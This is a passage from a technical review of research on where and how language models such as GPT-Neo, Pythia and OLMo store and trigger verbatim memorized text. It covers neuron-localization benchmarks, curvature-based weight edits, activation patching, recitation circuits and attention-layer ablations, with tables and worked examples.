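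The table gives the percentage of changed neurons that each method found when 1% of the value vectors had changed. The first number in each cell is for a method's top 1% of neurons in each layer, and the second is for its top 5%.

| Method | GPT-2 124M | GPT-2-XL | Pythia 2.8B | Pythia 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 49.5 / 87.4 | 29.7 / 48.1 | 34.3 / 72.1 | 36.8 / 76.4 |
| Slimming | 48.1 / 80.7 | 19.3 / 41.1 | 37.0 / 61.5 | 39.9 / 66.5 |
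| Zero-Out | 24.9 / 53.8 | 4.1 / 13.7 | 10.6 / 21.4 | no result |
| Integrated Gradients | 20.5 / 49.9 | 4.3 / 13.3 | 11.6 / 23.9 | 12.8 / 27.2 |
| Activations | 3.0 / 13.3 | 2.1 / 12.0 | 7.8 / 30.5 | 7.9 / 27.3 |
| Random choice | 1.0 / 5.0 | 1.0 / 5.0 | 1.0 / 5.0 | 1.0 / 5.0 |

Every method beat chance, and the two pruning methods did best in all four models. The rest of the ranking varied more. Slimming beat Hard Concrete in both Pythia models at 1%, and Activations rose from last place to third in Pythia 2.8B at 5%.

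Even the best methods misidentified many neurons. In Pythia 6.9B, the top 1% of neurons ranked by Hard Concrete contained 36.8% of the changed neurons, so about 63% of those selected were wrong. The top 5% contained 76.4% of the changed neurons, but about 85% of those selected were wrong. Results were better when the text was stored in fewer neurons. When about 37 of GPT-2 124M's 36,864 MLP neurons (0.1%) had changed, Hard Concrete's top 37 included about 21 of them.

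The pruning methods may do better because they test many neurons together. Zero-Out, like the search for single heads in Pythia, misses parts whose function other parts can take over.

Zero-Out may also be better than its score indicates. Recall can depend on a part of the model that learning never changed, as in the earlier "unsubscribe" example, and this benchmark would count that part as an error. The benchmark measures how well a method finds where learning happened, and it does so only in an artificial case, where 37 random neurons are trained on a text until the model can reproduce it almost perfectly. Normal training doesn't confine learning this way, and the changes it makes are probably harder to find.

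### Switching off the located neurons

For their second benchmark, Chang and colleagues used passages that models had memorized during ordinary training. They collected 505 passages for each of the two Pythia models by giving the model 32 tokens and checking whether it could produce the next 48 almost exactly. OpenAI has not published GPT-2's training data, so the researchers tested GPT-2-XL on likely candidates, including speeches, poems, the MIT licence and the digits of pi, and found 105 memorized passages.

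For each passage, they switched off the neurons that a method ranked highest in each layer except the lowest, where removing neurons harmed all memorized passages. They then measured how much the model had forgotten of the target passage and of the other memorized passages, and how its perplexity on ordinary text had changed. They ruled out retraining the located weights because, as earlier work had argued, such an edit can succeed even when the method has located the wrong weights.

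Hard Concrete did best again. In Pythia 6.9B, disabling the 0.5% of neurons it selected, about 82 per layer, made the model forget 57.7% of the target's tokens on average. Chang and colleagues tested each token with the correct text before it, so an early error could not cause later ones. Forgetting measured this way is much stronger evidence of lost recall than a failure to reproduce the text exactly.

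However, none of the five methods could erase the target without damaging other memorized passages, which suggests that the passages share neurons. Other memorized passages are good controls because the model predicts them about as confidently as the target. If Chang and colleagues had checked only perplexity on ordinary text, the neurons might have looked far more specific to the target than they are. The head ablations in Pythia lacked a comparison with other memorized passages.

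Passages could share neurons because they have similar content, or because some neurons support confident recitation in general. The set contains no near-duplicates, so shared wording is probably not the main reason. To separate the two explanations, one could remove the neurons for one software licence and check whether this damages recitation of other licences more than recitation of poems.

### Directions instead of neurons

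Even if memorized and ordinary text use the same neurons, changing several weights together may separate them. Suppose one output of a layer has the weights (3, 1). Ordinary text produces the inputs (1, 1), so the output is 3 + 1 = 4. A memorized passage produces the inputs (1, −1), so the output is 3 − 1 = 2, and the model can recite the passage only if this output is 2.

| Weights | Output on ordinary text | Output on the passage |
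|---|---|---|
| (3, 1), original | 4 | 2 |
| (0, 1), first weight zeroed | 1 | −1 |
| (3, 0), second weight zeroed | 3 | 3 |
| (2, 2), both weights changed | 4 | 0 |

Zeroing either weight damages the output on ordinary text. Lowering the first by 1 and raising the second by 1 removes only the part needed for the passage. A fixed combination of changes like this is a direction in weight space.

To find directions of this kind, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, used the curvature of the loss, which measures how quickly its slope changes as the weights move. A trained model's weights can move a long way in a low-curvature direction with little effect on the loss. Earlier studies had associated memorized examples with high curvature, since a small change to the right weights can destroy the memory. Merullo and colleagues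 argue that the directions used for memorization have low curvature in an average over many texts, because each memorized passage is sensitive to its own directions, while shared abilities rely on the same directions across texts. For example, a direction with a curvature of 50 for one passage in 1,000 and 0 for the rest has an average of 0.05, while a shared direction with a curvature of 1 for every text has an average of 1.

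In the two-weight example, with a squared-error loss, the curvature along each direction is proportional to the average squared input along it. If 99 of 100 texts produce the inputs (1, 1) and one produces (1, −1), the average is 1.98 along the first direction and 0.02 along the second. Someone could therefore find the passage's direction by measuring curvature, without knowing which text the model had memorized.

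The full curvature matrix is too big to compute for a real layer. For one MLP matrix in GPT-Neo 125M, it would have 5.6 trillion entries. Merullo and colleagues used an approximation called K-FAC, which needs only two smaller matrices, A and G. A is the average of a · aᵀ, where a is the vector entering the weights, and G is the average of g · gᵀ, where g is the error at their output. For the same GPT-Neo matrix, A and G would have about 10 million entries in total.

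Each of these matrices has a set of perpendicular directions, its eigenvectors, and an eigenvalue for each that gives the average squared size of the inputs or errors along it. With vⱼ and μⱼ for A, and uᵢ and λᵢ for G, the weight matrix W is a sum of components

W = Σ Cᵢⱼ · uᵢ · vⱼᵀ, where Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀ · W · vⱼ,

and the approximate curvature of each component is λᵢ · μⱼ. The edit keeps the components with the highest curvature until they account for a chosen share of the total, and sets the rest to zero. For example, if λ is 4 and 1 and μ is 3 and 1, the four curvatures are 12, 4, 3 and 1. With a threshold of 60%, only the first component survives, however large the coefficients of the others are.

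They computed A and G from about 20 million tokens of training text for OLMo 2. In the 7-billion-parameter model, they edited two of the three MLP matrices in layers 23 to 25, with a threshold of 60%. The decomposition doesn't require a list of memorized passages, but they used one to decide which layers to edit.

Memorized text and other text both use the flat directions and the top ones, but to moderately different degrees. At the MLP input in layer 22, memorized text activated the flattest half of the directions 23.1% more strongly than other text did, while other text activated the top 10% of directions 26% more strongly.

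### What the curvature edit removes

Merullo and colleagues tested the edit on memorized training passages, with 64-token prefixes and 48-token continuations, and on historical quotations, where the model had to supply the last eight tokens. They compared it with two other methods. The first, BalancedSubnet, trains a mask that switches off individual weights, using a list of passages to forget. The second, which requires no text, uses singular value decomposition (SVD) to split a weight matrix into components ranked by size, then removes the smallest.

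| Model and edit | Passages recited | Quotations completed | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B, unedited | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.04 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.59 |
| Curvature edit | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.84 |
| SVD edit | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.49 |
| OLMo 2 1B, unedited | 98.5% | 98.5% | 23.19 |
| BalancedSubnet | 3.0% | 57.0% | 25.41 |
| Curvature edit | 2.8% | 27.7% | 26.53 |
| SVD edit | 3.2% | 39.6% | 26.94 |

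The curvature edit suppressed the quotations much better than BalancedSubnet, which had been trained to forget other passages. This suggests that the edit acts on something many memorized texts share. Perplexity was lower with the curvature edit than with BalancedSubnet in the larger model, but higher in the smaller one.

As with the head ablation in Pythia, general damage could explain the result for the long passages. If a damaged model still had a 93% chance of predicting each token correctly, it would complete only about 3% of the 48-token continuations. But it would complete 56% of the eight-token quotations, and the larger model completed only 16.1%. That model's perplexity rose by 20%, so ordinary prediction also suffered, though the loss of memorized text looks disproportionate.

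The SVD edit is a more serious problem for the curvature explanation, because in the larger model it did about as well without any information on curvature. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the two decompositions may partly pick out the same directions. Curvature has a clearer advantage in the smaller model and in an image classifier trained with 10% wrong labels. In the classifier, the curvature edit cut the share of wrong labels that the model reproduced from 81.6% to 3.5%. The model then gave the true label for 66.5% of those images, up from 10.5% before the edit and compared with 58.9% after the SVD edit. The curvature edit also raised accuracy on new images from 67.0% to 71.7%. The recovery of the true labels is good evidence that the edit removed the memorized answers and left general features in place.

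In the larger OLMo model, the edit also damaged abilities other than verbatim memorization. The model kept 95 to 106% of its original scores on logical reasoning, 93 to 99% on questions that came with a source text, 74 to 86% on factual questions without a source, and 66 to 74% on mathematics. The losses in mathematics seem to have come mainly from arithmetic. In one word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote out the same steps as the original, including the final sum of 20 + 80 + 160, but gave the total as 220 instead of 260. Rare facts also suffered more than common ones. Accuracy fell by 78% on naming companies' chief executives but changed little on naming countries' largest cities.

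BalancedSubnet did less damage on a set of school mathematics problems. It lowered the model's score from 67.5% to 61.0%, while the curvature edit lowered it to 44.7%. The flat directions therefore seem to contain whatever only a few texts need, including rare facts and exact calculation as well as memorized passages. Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that some of these directions could hold precise and sophisticated mechanisms instead of memorized material.

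### Later work with curvature

*AI Engram* (2026) applies the K-FAC approximation to one chosen memory. It estimates the memory's share of a weight matrix as

W⁺ ≈ W · Σ⁺ · (Σ⁺ + Σ⁻)†,

where Σ⁺ summarizes the inputs that the memory produces, Σ⁻ those that other data produce, and † stands for a generalized inverse. If the memory contributes 3 units of squared input along some direction and everything else contributes 1, the formula assigns three quarters of the weight along that direction to the memory. This divides a weight according to which inputs use it now, so it can't establish which text the model learned it from. K-FAC itself also ignores connections between layers and assumes that, within a layer, inputs are independent of errors.

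*CrispEdit* (2026) uses directions of low curvature for the opposite purpose, making new edits to a model there to avoid changing its existing abilities. If Merullo and colleagues are right, rare facts and arithmetic also rely on these directions, so the edits could harm both, and tests on common tasks might miss the damage.

Work on image generators gives another reason to doubt that average curvature can locate a single passage. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) measures curvature with respect to the input image instead of the weights. It reports that the curvatures of training and validation images separate once a model starts to memorize, but that an image's curvature does not reflect how many copies of it were in the training data.

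### What success would prove about each unit

A mask over single weights can be very precise, but it may stop recitation without locating the memorized text. After BalancedSubnet was applied to OLMo 2 7B, the model often responded to a memorized prefix by repeating the word "measure". Training the mask apparently selected weights that could disrupt the output, which need not be the weights that encode the passage.

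Success with neurons would be easier to interpret, because each neuron has a definite input pattern and output. If switching off a small set of neurons erased one passage but left equally well-memorized passages intact, that passage would depend on neurons the others don't need. Chang and colleagues came close to erasing a passage this way, but not to leaving the others intact.

The existence of a weight direction that removes a passage proves very little. If one model is trained with a passage and an otherwise identical model is trained without it, the difference between their weights is a direction. Moving the first model along it removes the passage, even if every weight has to change. The curvature result is interesting because Merullo and colleagues found their directions from statistics on general training text. Their edit partly separates memorized text as a class from widely shared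 abilities, but it does not assign any particular direction to any particular passage.

With all three units, a model may stop reciting a text and still retain traces of it. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) reports that, on a small test model, a weight-editing method called MEMIT reduced recall by four orders of magnitude but did not change the score of a probe, a simple classifier that detects signs of memorization in the model's internal activations. The probe does not recover the wording, so some of the text may be gone, but the model still processed prefixes from the memorized text in a recognizably different way.

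## Which words in the prompt set off recall, and what keeps it going?

A transformer applies the same weights at every token position, so proving that certain neurons hold the newsletter passage would not show when the model uses them. GPT-Neo might retrieve the whole passage once, while reading the prompt, or a little more of it at every token. A single retrieval should leave an internal state that determines the entire continuation, which gradual retrieval would not. Researchers investigate this by changing the prompt, or the internal states at particular positions, and checking how the recitation changes.

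### Replacing one token at a time

Stoehr and colleagues replaced the tokens in a 50-token prefix one at a time with random tokens from the vocabulary. After each replacement, they let GPT-Neo 125M continue the text and recorded how far the exact match fell. In the newsletter passage, replacing "email" reduced the exact match from 50 tokens to 5, although the word comes about 20 tokens before the generated part. A few distinctive tokens also had large effects in other memorized passages, sometimes from early in the prefix.

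Stoehr and colleagues then averaged the losses over 50 memorized and 50 non-memorized passages. For the non-memorized passages, they compared the output with what the model writes when the prefix is intact, since it never produced the true text. Replacing tokens near the end of the prefix disrupted the output most, and memorized passages were harder to disrupt than the others. They suggest that memorized passages are more "baked" into the model, while other text easily changes to an equally likely paraphrase.

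Confidence alone could produce this difference. In the models that Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro examined, the top token's lead over the second-ranked token was much larger on memorized text than on other text. If that also holds in GPT-Neo, a replacement that narrows the lead by a given amount will change fewer predictions on memorized text than on other text.

### What GPT-Neo writes after a disruption

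After one disruption of the newsletter passage, GPT-Neo wrote part of a web address and then "The D.C. Brief is a weekly newsletter focused on the latest news", which kept the subject but not the original wording. Its continuation of the Major League Baseball notice was much worse, with "othershaped breakdown may loom" and a mention of Yamaha. Stoehr and colleagues describe the disrupted continuations as mostly valid in grammar and meaning, but that description fits the baseball example poorly.

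The most informative example is the sign-up notice from *The Nation*, whose true continuation begins "three actions in your inbox every week". The disrupted version begins "03 in your inbox every week" and then reproduces the rest of the printed passage, including the thank-you line and the offer of a subscription for $2 a month. Its exact match is still 0 because the first token is wrong.

A large drop in exact match can therefore mean that the model stopped reciting, or only that it got a word wrong. The recovery also suggests that recited text can serve as a prompt for what follows. The thank-you line isn't in the prefix, so the model couldn't have copied it from there.

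### Training models with and without a passage

Researchers cannot tell from a finished model alone what it would have predicted if it had never seen a passage. Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, approximated this by training models in pairs. They continued training two copies of a saved Pythia checkpoint on the same data in the same order, except that for one copy, the treatment model, they replaced some of the data with new sequences at regular intervals. The control model never saw these sequences, so the injected text accounts for the difference between the two.

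They collected 100 sequences of 256 tokens from material published after the Pile's cut-off date, including news, Wikipedia articles, research papers, quotations from novels and code in new programming languages. None shared more than 50 characters with the Pile. They also made a version of each sequence with its tokens in random order.

To measure memorization, they prompted the model with every stretch of 8, 16, 32 or 64 tokens from a sequence and recorded the longest correct continuation, up to 64 tokens. They left out prompts that contained the first eight tokens of the answer. Testing every stretch can detect more memorized text than testing one fixed prefix, because any part of the sequence can set off recall.

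With one injection every 50,000 training examples, models that started from later checkpoints memorized longer stretches. The 2.8-billion-parameter model also memorized more than the 160-million-parameter one, although it was trained on each sequence 20 times rather than 40. Huang and colleagues conclude that better language models memorize more easily.

### Is one exposure enough?

In a sample of text that Pythia 6.9B had memorized, Huang and colleagues found that 94% of the sequences occurred at least once per 5 million training examples, or about 20 times in the whole deduplicated Pile. They inspected the remaining 6% by hand:

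| Type of text | Share of the rare cases |
|---|---|
| Templates whose variable content is usually in the prompt | 54% |
| Variants of other texts, differing in spacing, punctuation or wording | 21% |
| Number series and repeating patterns | 17% |
| Combinations of frequent phrases | 8% |

The list of medical abbreviations that an earlier checkpoint could already complete belongs to the last group. Exact string matching misses near copies, so the count for the variants was too low. Huang and colleagues say that these cases overlap with what Prashanth and colleagues call reconstructed and recollected text. If so, models may not have learned all recollected text from the few copies that researchers counted.

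They also tested single exposure directly by injecting a sequence into one batch and training the model for another 200 steps. They repeated this with 16 sequences and their shuffled versions. With 128 examples in the batch, Pythia 6.9B reproduced at most about 12 tokens of an original sequence on average, and about 5 tokens of a shuffled one. Recall peaked 25 to 100 steps after the exposure, probably because of momentum in the optimizer.

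Larger batches reduced recall, since each passage then contributes less to the update. The 224-token passage made up 1/128 of the batch in this experiment, but it would make up only about 1/9,400 of a real Pythia batch, which contains 1,024 examples of 2,048 tokens each. The experiment also used about twice the normal learning rate and a fresh optimizer, which gives the first few batches unusual influence. These conditions should have made memorization easier, so the short recall is good evidence that models of this size rarely memorize a long passage from one exposure.

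Shorter leaks are still possible. A phone number could fit in twelve tokens, although private identifiers are probably more like the shuffled text, where recall was much shorter. Larger models might also need fewer exposures to memorize text.

Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, found a similar need for repetition when they trained models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters from scratch. They repeated book excerpts between 1 and 128 times, with 500 excerpts at each frequency. No model reproduced 50 tokens exactly from an excerpt seen fewer than eight times. At eight exposures, only the largest model did so, and for just two excerpts. At 128 exposures, it continued 248 excerpts without error for 8,000 tokens from a 50-token prompt. Biderman and colleagues also consider the need for substantial repetition well supported, citing results from the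 newer Hubble models.

### Which recited tokens depend on the prompt?

Huang and colleagues used activation patching to test whether the prompt puts the model into a single state that encodes the whole passage. If it did, every recited token should depend on that state. While the model recited a memorized sequence, they replaced the residual stream at one prompt token and one layer with the corresponding state from a random Pile text, and checked whether the next recited token stayed the same. They repeated this for every prompt token, layer and recited token.

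Let p(l) be the share of replacements at location l after which the model still produces the memorized token. The dependency score for that token is

d = 1 − min p(l),

where the minimum is over all prompt positions and layers. If replacing one particular state changes the token in 80% of attempts, and no other state matters more, the score is 0.8. (The printed formula has a maximum instead of a minimum, but the first recited token would then not get the score of 1 that Huang and colleagues assign it.)

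The Stanford AI Lab account illustrates the result with the opening sentence of the first Harry Potter book, which ends "perfectly normal, thank you very much". The model's prediction of "thank" depends on the name "Dursley", especially the state at that name in layer 9. But its prediction of "much" depends only on "thank" and "very", which it has just produced, and no single state in the original prompt affects it.

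Across 50 sequences, the share of recited tokens that depended on the prompt fell as the recitation went on. Tokens that did not depend on the prompt often depended on earlier tokens they were grammatically linked to. For example, a direct object depended on the verb before it, and a closing bracket on the opening one. Where the text had no clear structure, recited tokens depended on more of the prompt, particularly its rarer tokens. Results for Pythia 6.9B were similar to those for the small model.

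Part of the decline comes from the test itself, since the first recited token always scores 1 because the model computes it directly from the last prompt position. The patches also changed only one state at a time. If several prompt tokens carry the same information, replacing any one of them may have no effect, even though the recited token still depends on the prompt as a whole. Replacing all the prompt states together, while leaving the recited tokens in place, would show how far recitation can continue without the original trigger.

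Most of the dependencies involved states in the middle layers, where a token's vector already reflects its context. Huang and colleagues conclude that the trigger is a set of abstract features spread over several tokens rather than an exact string. When they reworded the Harry Potter prompt, Pythia 6.9B still completed the sentence after "Mr and Mrs Slytherin, of number twenty-one, Privet Drive", but not after a version with the name Kingsley and the original address.

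Features such as "a Harry Potter name" explain some of these results but not all. The name Weasley triggered the recitation when the prompt contained "residing at four Privet Drive" but not with the original wording, "of number four, Privet Drive". Changing "proud" to "glad" stopped the recitation even when the prompt still named the Dursleys. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that similar prompts don't always work, but they found that related words worked more often than random ones.

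### Moving internal states from one model to the other

Huang and colleagues also used the paired models to examine 2,000 recited tokens from 120 sequences that a 160-million-parameter treatment model had memorized. The control model, which had never seen the sequences, predicted about 25% of these tokens correctly. This is the most direct evidence that recited passages contain tokens the model can supply from general language knowledge.

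For the remaining tokens, they copied internal states from the treatment model into the control model while both processed the same prompt. Copying the final layer's state made the control model produce the next memorized token in 85% of cases, so the two models' states were largely compatible. But the control model rarely continued correctly for more than one or two tokens, and almost never for four, which shows that the copied state contained the next token but not the whole passage.

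They also asked whether each layer had to change for the model to memorize the text. For an MLP layer, they compared how often the control model produced the memorized token in three conditions. In all three, it received the treatment model's states around the MLP. The MLP itself either worked on the control model's own input (none), received the treatment model's input (in), or had its output replaced by the treatment model's output (out). The measure is

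R = (p_in − p_none) / (p_out − p_none),

where p is the success rate in each condition. If the three rates are 20%, 50% and 70%, R is 60%. The control model's unchanged MLP then achieves 60% of the improvement that the treatment model's MLP output gives.

R was above 50% for most attention and MLP layers, but about 30% for the MLPs in layers 1 and 3 and the attention in layers 1 and 4. Huang and colleagues think these components are likely to hold memorized information. They conclude that recitation otherwise mostly reuses computations the model learned from ordinary text.

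A high R shows only that a layer can process the treatment model's input without having memorized the passage. That input may already contain information retrieved by earlier layers. The two models also separated only recently, so most of their layers would be similar anyway. Biderman and colleagues say the result shows that over half of the successful interventions rely only on general language-modelling components. This claim is too strong, because the control model cannot produce these tokens without states from the treatment model.

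In an appendix, Huang and colleagues froze parts of the model before injecting the sequences. With one injection per 10,000 examples, a model with frozen attention memorized 40 tokens on average, about 80% as many as a model whose weights could all change. At one per 50,000, neither the model with frozen attention nor one that could change only its attention weights memorized any of the sequences. Huang and colleagues infer that memorization requires changes to the MLP layers, while attention patterns learned from other text are largely good enough. This fits what Nguyen and colleagues found in small transformers. However, Pythia's MLP layers have about twice as many weights as its attention layers, which gives them more room to store text.

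### Starting a recitation and keeping it going

Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025), in *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, looked for the connections in GPT-Neo 125M that decide whether a recitation begins. They found 4,047 Wikipedia passages in the Pile that the model recites perfectly from a 50-token prefix. They then shortened each prefix until the continuation no longer resembled the original. They called this the point of divergence, where one more token of the true text would make the model return to the original passage.

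They built two sets of paired prompts around this point. The first set concerns how recitation starts. One prompt describes a South Korean fencer, and GPT-Neo continues with "who", whereas the memorized text has a full stop. The other describes a South Korean sprinter in a passage the model has not memorized, and GPT-Neo predicts a full stop there. The second set concerns how recitation continues. Both prompts begin the same way, but one adds the next memorized token and the other adds the token GPT-Neo predicts instead. For example, after "is a Pakistani", one has "field" and the other has "politician".

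A circuit is a small set of connections between heads, MLP layers and the output that accounts for most of a behaviour. GPT-Neo has about 32,500 such connections. Lasy and colleagues estimated each one's importance by multiplying the difference between its activations on the two prompts by a gradient averaged over steps between them. They then looked for the smallest set that achieved at least 85% of the effect of exchanging all of them.

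The smallest circuit for starting recall had 141 connections, and the smallest for continuing it had 14. The starting circuit also worked on the continuing task. When GPT-Neo was given activations from the diverging prompt, it chose the memorized token in 12.9% of cases, down from 97.4%. On the diverging path, activations from the memorized prompt raised how often it chose that token from 13.3% to 68.9%.

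The continuing circuits did less well on the starting task. The one with 14 connections achieved 41% of the full effect, by lowering the competing token's score without raising the memorized token's score. Lasy and colleagues conclude that starting circuits can also sustain a recitation, but continuing circuits cannot start one. However, a continuing circuit with 141 connections achieved 73% of the effect, so some of the asymmetry comes from circuit size.

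In these examples, the circuit may control how a short biography continues rather than whether the model recites it. Any competent model would predict "hockey" after "Pakistani field" and not after "Pakistani politician", even if it had not memorized the article. The two prompts differ only in their last token, so 14 connections may be enough simply to pass on which word came last. In the starting task, the full stop comes from a passage the model does not recite.

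Lasy and colleagues also tested the circuits on GitHub code, emails and web pages, using the continuing task. Both circuits could suppress the memorized token on this text, but restoring it was harder, and the starting circuit succeeded in only about half the cases. When they replaced activations with zeros or averages, the circuits no longer worked properly. They take this as a sign that the results depend heavily on the constructed pairs.

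They propose that a small trigger circuit controls when the model recites, while the text itself is stored throughout the model. The proposal is meant to reconcile two findings that don't actually conflict. They found that recitation is easier to stop than to start. Stoehr and colleagues found that memorized text is harder to disrupt than other text, which is a comparison between kinds of text, not between stopping and starting. The proposal may still be right, but neither study tests it directly.

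### Rare words and shuffled text

Stoehr and colleagues suspect that GPT-Neo recognizes a passage by its rare words, partly because they found a head that attends to such words. Huang and colleagues object that if a unique identifier were enough for memorization, shuffled sequences should be at least as easy to memorize as the originals, since they are full of unusual word combinations. In most of their models, the shuffled sequences were harder to memorize, although the gap narrowed when the sequences appeared more often.

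But shuffling leaves the set of words unchanged, so a "bag of rare words" would identify both versions equally well. Shuffling does change how much the model has to store. Suppose that, after recognizing the passage, the model needs 4 bits of information per token to reproduce ordinary prose, because grammar and topic rule out most alternatives, and 12 bits per token to reproduce shuffled text. A 50-token continuation then takes 200 bits as ordinary prose and 600 bits when shuffled, so shuffled text could be harder to memorize even if the model recognized it perfectly. The result shows that recognizing a passage is not enough to reproduce it, but rare words may still help the model recognize it.

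Experiments with random strings support a role for distinctive cues. Speicher, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Memorisation in LLMs*, trained models repeatedly on strings of 1,024 random letters. The models memorized strings drawn from 26 letters faster than strings drawn from two, although the two-letter strings contain less information. One likely reason is that short prefixes are more distinctive in a larger alphabet. A given three-letter prefix occurs about 128 times in a two-letter string of this length, but usually at most once in a 26-letter string, so there it is enough to identify the position.

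Even so, the exact local prefix produced considerably better predictions when the rest of the context also reflected the mix of letters in the string. Speicher and colleagues also found that a shorter prefix was enough after repeated exposure to the string. A trigger can therefore combine a distinctive local cue with broader information about the text, so the rare-word and distributed accounts are compatible.

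Recall also depends on where in the training text the prompt begins. Xu and colleagues found that it was strongest when the prompt began with the opening tokens of a training segment, and fell sharply when the prompt began further into the same segment. Longer prompts made up for only part of the loss. Removing the special token that marks the beginning of a document made almost no difference to prompts that began with the opening text, so the text itself could serve as the cue. However, each excerpt occupied the same place in the context window every time it appeared in training. Web boilerplate appears at many places in documents, so its recall may depend less on position.

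*Apertus* (2025) used a training loss that masks selected tokens and found no verbatim memorization of test excerpts repeated up to 128 times. It suggests that the masking keeps the opening tokens from becoming an anchor for the rest.

Models can recite some training text without a distinctive prompt. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) reports that models given no prompt, or one common word, reproduced about as much training text as models given training prefixes. In OLMo 3, the longest matching stretch averaged 53.4 tokens without a prompt and 26.9 with a training prefix. More natural prompts produced much less copying. A model can apparently generate the opening of a memorized text and then continue from its own words, though these results don't show how easily someone could extract a particular passage.

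One could compare the two accounts on a chosen passage by replacing the states of all its rare words together, and then those of an equal number of common words at similar distances from the continuation. If rare words mainly identify the passage, replacing their states should disrupt recall much more before the first recited token than halfway through the recitation.

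## Why do some studies point to lower layers and others to upper layers?

Most of the evidence from gradients points to the lower layers. In GPT-Neo 125M, these layers account for a larger share of the gradient on memorized paragraphs than on other text. In Pythia, Eichin and colleagues found that memorized sequences were most sensitive to changes in the lower layers throughout training. Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the same two model families in *Analyzing Memorization in Large Language Models through the Lens of Model Attribution*. They attributed memorization mainly to attention in the upper layers and considered the lower layers crucial for general ability.

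### Bypassing attention one layer at a time

Menta and colleagues made one edited copy of a model for each of its layers. In each copy, all the heads in the chosen layer attend only to the current token. This sets αᵢᵢ to 1 and every other share of attention to 0, so a head adds

W_O · W_V · xᵢ

to the residual stream at position i. The layer can still process the current vector, but it cannot bring in anything from earlier tokens. MLP layers and normalization work as before. Menta and colleagues avoided setting the attention output to zero because, they say, this shifts the distribution of values that the rest of the network receives and makes the model write gibberish.

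They tested GPT-Neo models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters and Pythia models with 1.4 to 12 billion. For each family, they used 15,000 passages that models of every size had largely memorized, with continuations of 50 tokens for GPT-Neo and 32 for Pythia. They measured how often a model reproduced the whole continuation, what share of tokens matched, and the completion entropy, which is

−Σ p(v) · log p(v)

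for each prediction, added up over the continuation. It is low when the model is confident, even if it is confident in the wrong word. To track general ability, they used perplexity on WikiText, the last-word test LAMBADA and three multiple-choice tests: ARC-Easy (school science), PIQA (everyday physical tasks) and HellaSwag (the most plausible ending to a description).

When attention was bypassed in a single layer from the last quarter of GPT-Neo 1.3B, the model reproduced much less memorized text exactly, while its benchmark scores fell by an amount Menta and colleagues call negligible. They plot the results for each layer but don't give the values. Some edited copies of GPT-Neo 2.7B scored higher than the original on LAMBADA. The pattern was similar in all six models, although larger models lost less of their memorized text.

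Bypassing a lower layer also stopped nearly all recitation, but it reduced benchmark accuracy to chance. Given a news story about unicorns in the Andes, GPT-Neo 1.3B continued it coherently without attention in a late layer, but produced disconnected or repeated words without attention in an early one. Bypassing the first layer, however, sometimes left benchmark scores high even though the model could no longer write a coherent sentence.

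When Menta and colleagues bypassed a whole quarter of the layers at once, in an appendix experiment, exact reproduction fell to nearly zero in every model, whichever quarter they chose. The last quarter stood out only because bypassing it lowered benchmark scores the least. So their experiments don't show that recitation depends more on upper layers than on lower ones. Suppose that bypassing a lower layer cuts recitation from 100% to 0% and benchmark accuracy from 60% to 25%, while bypassing an upper layer cuts them to 20% and 59%. Recitation depends more on the lower layer, but someone who wants to reduce recitation and keep a working model would do better to bypass the upper one.

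Chen and colleagues ablated single attention heads in Pythia and found that heads in the lower layers mattered more for recitation than those in the upper layers, which supports this reading.

The gap between recitation and benchmark scores could also arise because, as in the other ablations, slight damage to every prediction can break an exact match. The same damage might barely affect a multiple-choice question, which needs only one correct comparison. Measuring the share of matching tokens only partly solves this, because the model continues from its own output and one extra word can shift every later token out of position. Completion entropy avoids this shift because Menta and colleagues define it with the true text before each token, but it can rise even when the correct token is still the most likely one.

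They also found that scores fell less on the tests they class as reasoning (PIQA and ARC-Easy) than on those they class as language (HellaSwag and LAMBADA). In many layers, the bypass had almost no effect on the reasoning scores, and they suggest that these layers contribute almost exclusively to memorization. That conclusion goes too far, because the larger losses on the language tests suggest that at least some of these layers are useful for more than memorization. PIQA also offers only two answers per question, so a model that guesses still gets about half of them right.

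### A bound on the disturbance

Menta and colleagues also derive a mathematical reason why bypassing a lower layer might do more damage. They leave out the value and output matrices and consider only the vector xₙ at the last position. With normal attention, the stream after the attention step is xₙ + Σ αᵢ · xᵢ. With the bypass, it is 2xₙ. Because the shares of attention add up to 1, the difference is

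Σ αᵢ · (xₙ − xᵢ).

If M is the largest distance between xₙ and any earlier vector, this difference has a length of at most M · (1 − αₙ). Menta and colleagues then approximate the MLP as multiplication by a matrix W, which can stretch a vector by a factor of at most ‖W‖. After the whole layer, the disturbance is therefore at most

(1 + ‖W‖) · M · (1 − αₙ),

plus a term for the error of the approximation. If another layer follows, with matrix W′ and self-attention share α′ₙ, it can multiply the disturbance by up to (1 + ‖W′‖) · (1 + α′ₙ). A disturbance low in the network passes through many such layers and may grow in each of them, whereas one in the last layer has nowhere left to grow.

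However, a bound gives only the worst case, and the upper layer can have the larger bound. If we ignore approximation errors, consider two consecutive layers with ‖W‖ = 1, M = 1 and self-attention shares of 0.5. Bypassing the first layer causes a disturbance of at most 1 after that layer and at most 3 after the second. Bypassing the second layer causes a disturbance of at most 1. But if M is 4 in the second layer, the bound for bypassing it rises to 4 and becomes the larger of the two. Distances between vectors could well grow with depth, because each layer adds to the residual stream.

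The proof also changes only the last position, while the experiment changes attention at every position. More importantly, the bound has the same form for memorized text and any other text. It may help explain why models collapse without attention in their lower layers, but not why bypassing a layer near the top should harm recitation more than other abilities.

### Sorting memorized text by its attention patterns

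Dentan and colleagues (AAAI proceedings, March 2026) think the findings about layers conflict because researchers have mixed different kinds of memorized text. They first checked whether a model uses attention differently for recited, reconstructed and recollected text.

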